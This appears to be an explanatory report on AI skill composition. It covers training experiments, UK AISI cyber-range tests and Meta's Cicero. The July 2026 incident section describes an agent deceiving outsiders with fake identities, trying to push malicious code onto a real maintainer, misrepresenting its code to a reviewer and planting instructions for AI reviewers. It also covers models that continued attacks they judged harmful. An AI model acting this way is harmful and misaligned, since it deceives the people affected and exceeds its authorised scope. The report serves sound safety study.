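He and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. Errors accumulate over a long task, and a whole task produces intermediate results unlike the starting points in single-step practice. After a dozen insertions and deletions, for example, a list or tree may have a form that the model never saw when it practised one operation on a fresh example.

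They also ran a pilot study on tasks where models call software tools, and found preliminary evidence of the same pattern there.

### Joining ordinary problems

Developers can easily combine existing problems into new ones for training. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this with mathematics problems. It calls the answer to the first problem X, replaces a number in the second with Y, and adds a sentence linking the two. If the first answer is 7 and the replaced number is 1, the sentence is "Y is 6 less than X". The model must then solve the first problem to get the number it needs for the second.

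Their original purpose was to make easy problems useful again. A model trained by comparing its attempts at a problem learns nothing if it always gets the problem right or always gets it wrong. A small model trained on 12,000 ordinary problems soon solved about three quarters of them on every attempt.

Joined problems are harder even for models that can do the parts. One model's accuracy fell by 19.7 percentage points when the researchers joined problems from a standard test, and another's fell by 15.4. Training on joined problems then raised scores on ordinary competition problems, compared with the same kind of training on separate ones. These are the scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students:

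| Base model | Separate problems | Joined problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2% | 46.4% |

Joining problems also let the researchers create a much larger training set. When they kept the set the same size, the smallest model scored 27.3% and the largest 47.7%, so most of the largest model's gain didn't depend on having more problems. Training the smallest model on separate problems, then pairs, then chains of three raised its score to 37.9%. The results on arithmetic with symbols also suggest increasing length gradually, since a model can learn only from problems it sometimes solves.

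Better combining is only part of the reason for the gains. Joined problems are harder, and the model is unlikely to get the second answer right without the first, so rewarding the final answer also checks an intermediate step. Xu and colleagues credit both combining and this check.

They also found that training on problems that combined physics and mathematics worked better than training on separate problems from the two subjects, either mixed together or one subject after the other. DeepSeek's method of merging its specialists doesn't include this kind of combined practice.

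### Why long tasks teach combining

These experiments suggest that combining skills is partly a skill of its own. Practising skills separately improves it only a little, and mostly in models that can already combine skills to some degree. A modest amount of practice at combining them improves it a lot, and the improvement extends to longer chains, new arrangements and skills that the model has only practised alone. There was less transfer in the two-hop experiments with invented facts, but those models had to answer without writing out their steps, while the models in the reinforcement learning experiments could write as much as they needed.

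The fourth step of the argument about general models, that a model with several abilities can use them together, is therefore too simple. Llama had 25 string functions in one set of weights but could hardly use three of them in a row. However, it lacked only practice on pairs, and practice with one set of functions was enough to improve its use of another.

Working agents get a lot of practice at combining skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that recent progress in reasoning and coding models comes largely from reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and software engineering. To fix a bug, a model has to read the report, find the faulty code, change it, run the tests and use the error messages to decide what to change next. If it earns a reward only when the tests pass, mastering each step separately isn't enough. Longer tasks require more switches between skills, and after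 a failed step the model has to continue from a messy situation that a tidy exercise wouldn't include.

Developers have strong commercial reasons to train models on long tasks, because customers want finished work. This makes leaving particular combinations out of training an unreliable way to keep a general model from combining abilities. Zhao and colleagues' models learned to combine held-out skills without seeing any of those skills in a combined example. If a developer removed every example that combined persuasion with hacking, the model might still learn most of what it needed to combine them from practice on ordinary software projects.

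It is uncertain how far this transfer reaches. The largest model trained in these experiments had 30 billion weights, and most had fewer than 10 billion. Nearly all the tasks were short puzzles with answers that a program could check. String functions and number puzzles are also much more alike than writing a persuasive message and configuring a server. In addition, the person who receives a message can refuse, delay or become suspicious.

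Many of the puzzles, like the two-hop questions, specify what the model has to combine. A Skill-Mix request lists the skills, and a string problem gives the functions in order.

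## From single hacking tasks to whole network attacks in UK tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that has tested leading AI models since 2023, uses tasks closer to real work than string functions and number puzzles. It tests hacking skills one at a time, and also whether an agent can combine them in a long attack on a simulated network. Comparing the two sets of scores roughly measures the gap between having several abilities and completing a task that needs all of them.

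### Two kinds of test

In the short tests, the agent must find a weakness in one self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Each task focuses on a skill such as cryptography or working out what a finished program does. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. The lowest level is for people with a technical background who know little about security. Apprentice tasks need roughly one to three years of experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

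A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must carry out a long sequence of actions. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts inside the network without passwords and must take data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

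A range tests more fully than those puzzles whether abilities combine, because the agent has to plan the attack itself and often needs the result of one step for a later one.

### Scores up to the end of 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the best models succeeded on just over 10% of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and on 50% by the third quarter of 2025. A model first succeeded on an expert task in the second quarter of 2025. The report doesn't name the models.

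Progress on the ranges was slower. In December 2025, AISI wrote that models still struggled with realistic challenges that required success at several stages. On one range, AISI gave results for the first three of nine flags. Models increasingly found the first but rarely the second or third, even though AISI rated both at apprentice level. AISI scored each flag separately, so mistakes on earlier flags can't explain the low scores. But each flag required a sequence of actions, so a model that was fairly good at short apprentice tasks could still fail within a single stage.

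The same report found a similar gap in biology. Models could fetch the DNA sequences they needed from a database but had trouble assembling them into a complete design.

### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, as reported in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It did so in three of ten runs. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later that month, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the scores of several models on the same set of expert tasks. A dash means there is no figure.

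| Model | Reported | Expert short tasks | Average steps on The Last Ones | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | – | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 52% | – | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 69% | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71% | – | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | – | 6 of 10 |

AISI had earlier put Mythos Preview's score on expert tasks at 73%, and it later raised GPT-5.5's count of complete runs to three in ten. Whichever figures are used, both models solved about seven in ten expert tasks but finished the whole attack in two or three of ten attempts.

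Part of this gap may come from the length of the attack rather than the need to combine skills. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) helps separate the two explanations, because six of the isolated tasks would each take a human expert 8 to 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. Yet GPT-5.5 finished the 20-hour range in only three of ten attempts, and the newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten.

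Length alone therefore seems an incomplete explanation. But six tasks is a small sample, and AISI had few human timings for them. The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model, since these models did better on the six longest tasks than on expert tasks as a whole.

### The arithmetic of 32 steps

As with the chain of ten links, if an agent succeeds at each step with probability p and its failures are independent, it finishes all 32 steps with probability p³². At 95% per step, it finishes about 19% of its runs, and at 99%, about 72%. Completing three runs in ten implies a success rate of 96.3% per step, and completing six in ten implies 98.4%. Under these assumptions, the newer version of Mythos Preview would have needed only to cut its failure rate from 3.7% to 1.6% per step to double its complete runs.

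The same formula can be checked against the average number of steps an agent completes. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies that it should succeed at each step about 95.3% of the time and finish about two runs in ten, but it finished none. If the formula is right, that would happen about 9% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence against it, but it may mean that a few of the later steps are much harder than the rest.

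A more serious problem is that the formula treats every failed step as the end of the run. A working agent can notice that something went wrong and try again. If r is the chance that it notices and repairs a failure, its success rate per step becomes:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time on its first try and repairs four fifths of its failures, its success rate per step rises to 99%. Its chance of finishing all the steps rises from 19% to 72%, even though its first tries are no better. A test that allowed only one attempt at each step would not measure this improvement.

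Agents need feedback to repair their mistakes, and hacking usually gives it quickly because a password either works or doesn't. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) finds that extra computation helps most when agents can check their own work, as they can in programming and mathematics. On a healthcare test that offered little feedback, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. An agent trying to win a client's trust might not learn about a mistake for months, so hacking results could overstate how well it would recover from errors in that kind of work.

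Errors can also do more damage than the formula predicts, because later failures can depend on earlier ones. If an agent wrongly concludes at step 6 that a machine is a dead end, it may avoid that machine for the rest of the run and never reach the later steps, even if it would be good at them.

### What a long run demands

A range also requires abilities that a short task barely tests, most obviously memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a run of 100 million tokens far exceeds that limit. AISI's scaffold therefore compacts the history as the run goes on. If the compacted version leaves out a password the agent found earlier, the agent may have to find it again.

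The agent must also stay focused on its goal. On a network of 20 machines, it can spend hours on one that has nothing to do with the database. It has to decide which lead to follow, when to drop it and what to try instead. In a short task, the designers have already made most of these decisions by choosing the target.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) explains that many earlier models soon stopped making progress however long they ran, because they struggled to track the state of their work, recover from failures and plan far ahead. From November 2025, new models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allowed.

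### The effect of a larger budget

The amount of computation became an important factor in these newer models' results. About 8% of AISI's isolated tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average.

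AISI reported in July that no model had finished The Last Ones on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have made it look as if no model could combine the necessary skills, when the models only needed more tokens. Fixed budgets cause this error most often on the longest tasks, which also combine the most skills. On isolated tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let the leading models solve, 80% of the time, tasks that take humans about 14 hours, up from about 2 hours.

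The token budgets also suggest that completing the range takes something beyond what the isolated tasks require. Mythos Preview solved isolated tasks estimated to take people 8 to 12 hours within 2.5 million tokens. The range is estimated to take people at most two and a half times as long, but it took at least 12 times as many tokens. Much of the difference may come from exploring the network and deciding what to do next, although token use varies a lot even between isolated tasks of similar length.

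### A harder network, solved every time

The Last Ones has weak security, and its designers planted a route through it. AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger protections and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 runs, while GPT-6 Astra finished 11 and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

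The agents received only the final objective, which was to gain administrative control of the network's research section. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports medians per run of 15.4 hours, 73 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, built tools and combined what they had learned from different systems. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

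These runs are strong evidence that the models can use their separate skills together. Other strong models still show a gap between having the skills and combining them. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with Anthropic's model from June. On a range called Doing Life, Kimi finished three of ten runs and Mythos 5 finished two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model finished Zero Energy.

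### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones has no active defenders, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, a security team might cut the agent off at step 9 and change the passwords it had collected. The agent would also have less chance to recover from its errors, since any failed attempt could expose it. AISI therefore said it couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

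Zero Energy only partly addresses this. It had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. Zorz lists other limits. AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A configuration error also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended.

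AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The scores might still have been higher with a better scaffold, a larger budget or some human guidance. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may reflect a shortcut rather than the skill a task was meant to measure.

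For power-seeking capability, the narrow range of skills is a larger limitation. Cryptography and breaking into a web service are different skills, but one security specialist may well have both. Of the six jobs at the start of this report, the ranges draw on the software maintainer and the cloud administrator, with some of the strategy analyst's planning. They leave out the recruiter, the bookkeeper and the account manager, since agents don't have to persuade anyone or pay bills. Agents did try to influence real people in a July 2026 test that AISI ran with internet access, but that wasn't part of the exercise.

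The ranges also end when the agent reaches its objective, so they don't test whether it could keep what it gained, such as control of a network.

### Predicting whole tasks from their parts

A safety team that tests only component abilities could overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to carry out a whole attack. In April 2026, it might have seen a score of about 70% on expert tasks and assumed that the model could reliably complete one. It might also have multiplied the chances of success at each step and concluded that a long attack was practically impossible, without considering that the model might fix its mistakes along the way.

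The second mistake is more dangerous because whole-task scores can rise suddenly. An improvement from 90% to 99% per step looks modest on a component test, but over 32 steps it raises the chance of finishing from 3% to 72%. The gap between isolated and whole tasks has also closed quickly. Models first succeeded at an isolated expert task in the second quarter of 2025, first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, and got perfect scores on Zero Energy eight months after that. Failure on whole tasks may give developers some reassurance, but on this record that reassurance lasts for months rather than years.

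Component tests also stop being informative once the leading models solve nearly every task. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 59% on scenarios that required a whole attack, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because solving a task at least once is an easier standard than average success, but only the whole-attack scenarios leave much room to measure further progress.

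Models that score similarly on isolated tasks can also differ on whole attacks. In July 2026, AISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on isolated tasks but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on isolated tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. DeepSeek's method of merging specialist models might have preserved each skill better than the ability to combine them, but many other differences in training could explain the result. AISI also treats its range comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than isolated tasks.

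GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI notes that the record of a run isn't enough to tell whether a model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Researchers could test this by starting a fresh agent at step 12 with a short, accurate account of everything the first one had discovered. If the fresh agent succeeded, the model had the skill and had stalled because of the length of the run.

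## The July 2026 incident: coding, impersonation and persuasion in one run

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, an agent working on one of AISI's ranges went onto the real internet and wrote harmful code for a real software project. It used invented people to try to win the trust of the person in charge and press them to accept the code. AISI's ranges don't call for persuasion, and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone.

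### Nineteen actions in ten runs

To compare two ranges, UK AISI ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
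|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions as part of one sustained effort. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that OpenAI said its model's two actions involved using the internet in ways the test prompt prohibited.

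AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking to measure the most the models could do. The agents therefore didn't have to break out of anything, and AISI found no sign that they tried. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It has found no evidence of real-world harm.

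### The most serious run

The agent first tried permitted methods, which failed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent then concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and searched for related projects. It chose one whose maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, had nothing to do with the test.

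The agent researched the people behind the project and created accounts under false identities. It posted a plausible bug report in which it asked the maintainer to run a harmful program and hid instructions for any AI assistant that might read the report. Then it submitted a change to the project's code that included malicious code. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust.

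The agent emailed the maintainer to urge approval. An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious, but the agent kept going. It told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, 2026). When a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an honest mistake, pretended to fix them and tried to put the malicious code back. It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer never approved the change, and the run ended when the agent reached its token limit.

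| What the agent did | Ability | An ordinary job that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for another route when the permitted ones failed | Planning | Strategy analyst |
| Chose a project and studied the people behind it | Researching people | Recruiter |
| Wrote a change that looked useful and hid harmful code | Coding | Software maintainer |
| Hosted its files and watched for a response | Running servers | Cloud administrator |
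| Created people who didn't exist and wrote as them | Inventing identities | Mystery shopper |
| Urged the maintainer to approve the change | Persuasion | Account manager |
| Answered the warning and tidied up its earlier posts | Managing a reputation | Press officer |

These jobs include all of the six at the start of this report except the bookkeeper. Mystery shoppers and press officers do equally ordinary work. A mystery shopper has to pass for a customer, and a press officer has to make an awkward story sound better than it is.

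The stages also depended on one another. The agent needed an account before it could submit code, and it had to understand the project before it could write a believable change. Defending the change took technical and social skill at once, because a reply that misdescribed the code would not have convinced a programmer. Most of the experiments on combining skills used puzzles in which one answer feeds into the next. In this incident, the agent had to combine skills in a much less orderly way, and the people involved could challenge what it said.

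### What joined the abilities

AISI attributes the agent's behaviour to persistence. The agent kept looking for ways to reach a difficult objective, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. Unlike a model taking the Skill-Mix test, it had no list of the skills it would need. It worked out for itself that it needed a maintainer's approval and would have to persuade someone to get it.

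The agent relied on written summaries, which the scaffold makes during a long run, to keep track of its work. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a redacted summary from just before the agent submitted its code. It covers the people the agent had studied, the files it had prepared, the one account that still worked after GitHub had suspended two others, and a ranked list of next steps, including a fallback if the maintainer didn't respond. With these notes, the agent could recover from setbacks and use the results of one ability when applying the next.

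The notes also preserved a serious mistake by calling the maintainer and a second developer "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. The agent had in fact found them by searching GitHub for words that matched the exercise's theme. Since the project had no known connection to the range, even a successful attack would probably not have brought the agent any closer to its goal. The agent combined abilities well enough to sustain a campaign, but it was wrong about where the campaign led. The run is therefore better evidence of composition than of strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense.

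Faulty instructions made some of the tasks harder than AISI intended. In several runs, the prompt barred agents from the network they needed to solve the task properly. Mythos 5 received such a prompt in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden network in seven, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents targeted real people even though their instructions were enough to solve the task properly.

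### Messages for later agents

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and AISI found that later agents discovered and used them.

AISI ran these agents separately, but a note in a public place was enough to connect one run to the next. Later agents could use an account that an earlier agent had created, even if they might have failed to create one themselves. Theories about pooled agents predict something like this on a much larger scale. AISI calls the agents' behavior collaboration, although the help it describes went only from earlier agents to later ones.

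It is also the closest the agents came during the incident to keeping what they had gained. The accounts remained after the run that created them ended, until AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind.

### A hacking exercise that failed

There are good reasons not to read too much into the incident. The agents were playing attackers, with filters off and open internet access, and AISI hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies", which puts the responsibility on the testers. Others suspected marketing or a campaign for regulation. The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects this in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), saying it makes no sense for AI companies to set their own models up to fail.

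These conditions matter a great deal for judging how often a model would do such things in ordinary use, but less for judging what it is able to do. Mythos 5 could already write a convincing bug report and answer a suspicious programmer, since switching off a filter and telling a model to find a flag don't teach it those skills.

The agent's failure is a stronger objection to treating the run as proof of power-seeking capability. The agent could carry out every stage, but it wasn't persuasive enough to get the result it needed. A reviewer recognised the code as malicious, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment. Carlsmith's modular company leaves room for this kind of human refusal, and here it worked. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier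 that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The full sequence also happened only once in Mythos 5's 43 runs. The other eight runs with unsanctioned actions contained parts of it. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of them, the agent expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer. Agents also made a fake payment page to spread harmful software and tried to log in to a real developer's account. Anthropic separately searched a large body of transcripts after four incidents in another company's tests. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged and found nothing else as severe as those four incidents.

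The agent was trying to obtain a flag, and nothing suggests that it sought influence over the project for its own sake. But a person who wanted lasting access to other people's computers could use the same sequence, so the agent's aim has limited bearing on what the run shows about capability. Lasting access also has to survive discovery, and this attempt ended before the agent had anything to defend. The run is therefore evidence about trying to gain access, which is one part of power-seeking capability, but it shows very little about keeping that access.

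Keeping the abilities in separate models might have prevented the incident. A hacking model that was poor at dealing with people might have written the same code, but it would have had trouble inventing a contributor or arguing with a reviewer. A general model without internet access couldn't have contacted anyone, however persuasive it was. AISI chose to restrict access. It is building tighter network controls and live monitoring into its ranges, and open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. These restrictions preserve the abilities that AISI needs to test, but they protect only as long as the controls work.

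### Telling the model that the target was real

If Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer only because it mistook a real person for a fictional one, correcting that mistake should have stopped the attack. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published in October alongside the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, introduces an attempt to test this.

The researchers took the agent's notes from just before it submitted the code and replaced misleading words such as "personas". They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was long-standing and never mentioned in the task, and that the attack was out of scope, would affect real people and wouldn't lead to the flag. Mythos 5 continued from the edited notes in a simulation without internet access, where another AI system produced the responses to its actions.

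The model continued the attack in all 25 attempts with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25. "Continued" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.

The researchers also questioned the model directly at the same point. With about four clarifications in the notes, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. So it could work out the right answer, but it didn't act on it when it went back to the task.

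This looks like another failure of composition, like those in the two-hop experiments. Mythos 5 combined the abilities that helped it plan an attack and finish the task, but it didn't apply its judgement of harm to the plan, which would have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets a model complete its task, whether or not the evidence supports that reasoning. That would fit with how reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills, since rewarding a finished task strengthens whatever led to it. The researchers say their evidence is indirect, because they lack detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

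The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in Mythos 5's reasoning about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. The project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, and in 90% of its answers the model treated this as a sign that the project was a planted target, though a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The model also became more likely to say that the maintainer wasn't real as its attack went on. Yet a second model assessed the new evidence in 25 of these runs and judged that in 18 of them it pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise.

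Bad arguments like these also make a harmful plan harder to catch by reading the chain of thought. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitoring system would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three, all from Anthropic.

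### Newer models that rarely start

The replay puts a model in the middle of an attack. To see how often models would begin one, Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent has notes about its failed attempts at a hacking challenge. They counted how often models tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and sorted the reasons models gave when they didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so |
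|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 almost never attacked. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the later models did so much more often. Both explanations could be partly right.

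By contrast, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September that OpenAI's Astra attacked more often than its two predecessors. Astra's attack rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might behave differently on a real network.

Neither trend measures ability directly. The percentages count attempts, and another model simulated the maintainers, so a high score doesn't mean that a model could fool a careful programmer. The replay makes it fairly clear that a model with a low score may still be able to. GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver harmful code in at most 1% of the new scenarios, but all three frequently continued the attack when their notes put them in the middle of it. Continuing is a looser standard, since preparation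 counts, but a model without the necessary skills could have done little to continue the attack.

So these models seem to have kept the abilities but become less likely to start using them on outsiders. That may prevent most incidents of this kind, but it is a weaker protection than lacking the abilities, because it depends on the model recognising that it shouldn't act, and some models in the replay gave the right answer when asked but attacked anyway. For models held back mainly by practical obstacles, the protection is weaker still, since it may disappear when the obstacles do.

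Opus 5.5 is the exception, because it didn't attack in the replay either. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test. Its result of zero therefore doesn't show whether it could run such a campaign if it tried. To find out, a tester would have to instruct it to run one on a closed network, with people who had agreed to play the maintainers.

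## Cicero: a negotiator and a planner trained separately

Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain territory partly by talking to one another. It combines a network that writes messages with a planner that chooses moves. Cicero is old by AI standards, but unlike Carlsmith's chief executive made of modules, it is a real system that has played against people.

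### The game

Seven players each control a European country with a few armies and fleets. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who holds 18 supply centres wins outright. Each turn, the players negotiate non-binding agreements privately in pairs and then all submit their orders at once.

A unit can move, stay put or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. When two sides have equal support, usually neither moves, so a player without allies makes little progress. An ally can promise support and then not give it.

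Most games end without an outright winner. In the games Cicero played, a player with c supply centres then received this share of the points:

score = c² / (c₁² + c₂² + … + c₇²)

Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

### From a plan to a message

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a process that Cicero repeats whenever it sends or receives a message:

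1. A network reads the board and Cicero's conversations and predicts everyone's orders from how people have played in the past.
2. The planner adjusts these predictions, because players may depart from habit or break a promise when they would gain by it.
3. It then chooses the orders that should work best for Cicero against the predicted ones.
4. The system turns the plan into an "intent", which lists Cicero's own orders and the orders it hopes the recipient will give.
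5. The language model writes a message to fit the intent.
6. Filters reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position.

When the negotiation period ends, Cicero plays its latest plan.

For the second step, the planner assumes that each player tries to maximise this quantity:

U = expected score − λ · KL(player's choices ‖ human habit)

KL is the same measure of difference as in DeepSeek's formula for merging specialists, and λ sets how strongly a player sticks to habit. The predicted probability of an order is then proportional to its probability in human play multiplied by e^(Q/λ), where Q is the score the player can expect from that order.

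Suppose people in England's position keep a promise to retreat 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and attacking is worth an extra 5 percentage points of the final score. The planner raises the chance of an attack to about 40% if λ is 0.05, and to about 97% if λ is 0.01. Cicero uses a range of values to allow for both players who keep their word and players who don't.

The planner learned to judge positions by playing against itself, without seeing any messages. The language model, which has 2.7 billion weights, learned from internet text and then from almost 13 million messages people sent in 40,408 games.

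### A narrow connection

An intent is a short list of orders such as "A VIE - TYR", which sends the army in Vienna to Tyrolia. Human players' messages don't come with such lists, so the researchers trained another network to infer the orders behind each message. They used it to label the whole archive, and the language model learned to write the message that went with each list. During play, the planner supplies the current turn's orders.

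Experts judged 93% of the unfiltered messages to be consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a version without intents. The planner worked out which moves were legal or wise, so the language model didn't have to. Messages also informed the planning, since the network in the first step used incoming messages to predict orders.

The connection between negotiation and planning can be even narrower. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes agents that were trained for the silent version of Diplomacy and then negotiated binding contracts through a fixed protocol.

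The connection between Cicero's negotiator and planner was narrow but took a lot of work. The running system contains more than 20 networks. Sixteen of them only detect nonsense, and in live games they rejected about half of the language model's messages. The negotiator and planner have separate weights, but the researchers prepared the training data specifically so that the two would work together.

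### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who didn't know it was an AI. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. Negotiation turns lasted only five minutes, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure helped its mistakes go unnoticed.

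### How much each part contributed

The researchers also ran simulated games with parts of the system removed. In most of these games, one agent faced six "imitators", which talk and move as people typically do, but without planning.

| Agent | Six opponents | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Imitators | 32.0% |
| Cicero, sending no messages | Imitators | 13.7% |
| Diplodocus, a strong planner for silent games | Imitators | 11.3% |
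| Imitator, talking but not planning | Ciceros | 4.5% |

A planner that couldn't talk got roughly an even share or less, and an agent that only talked did very badly. Talking without planning also makes an agent easy to fool. In one position, a network trained only to imitate people gave a 94% chance that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send it to Belgium. England hadn't agreed to this, but the network now gave an 85% chance that the army would go to Belgium.

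These simulations are weaker evidence about the value of good negotiation. The imitators had learned that players who write a lot are usually friendly, so they favored players who sent more messages, regardless of content. A version of Cicero that sent about four times as many messages scored 50%, and a version without intents scored slightly higher than the normal one. Against six other Ciceros, extra messages made almost no difference.

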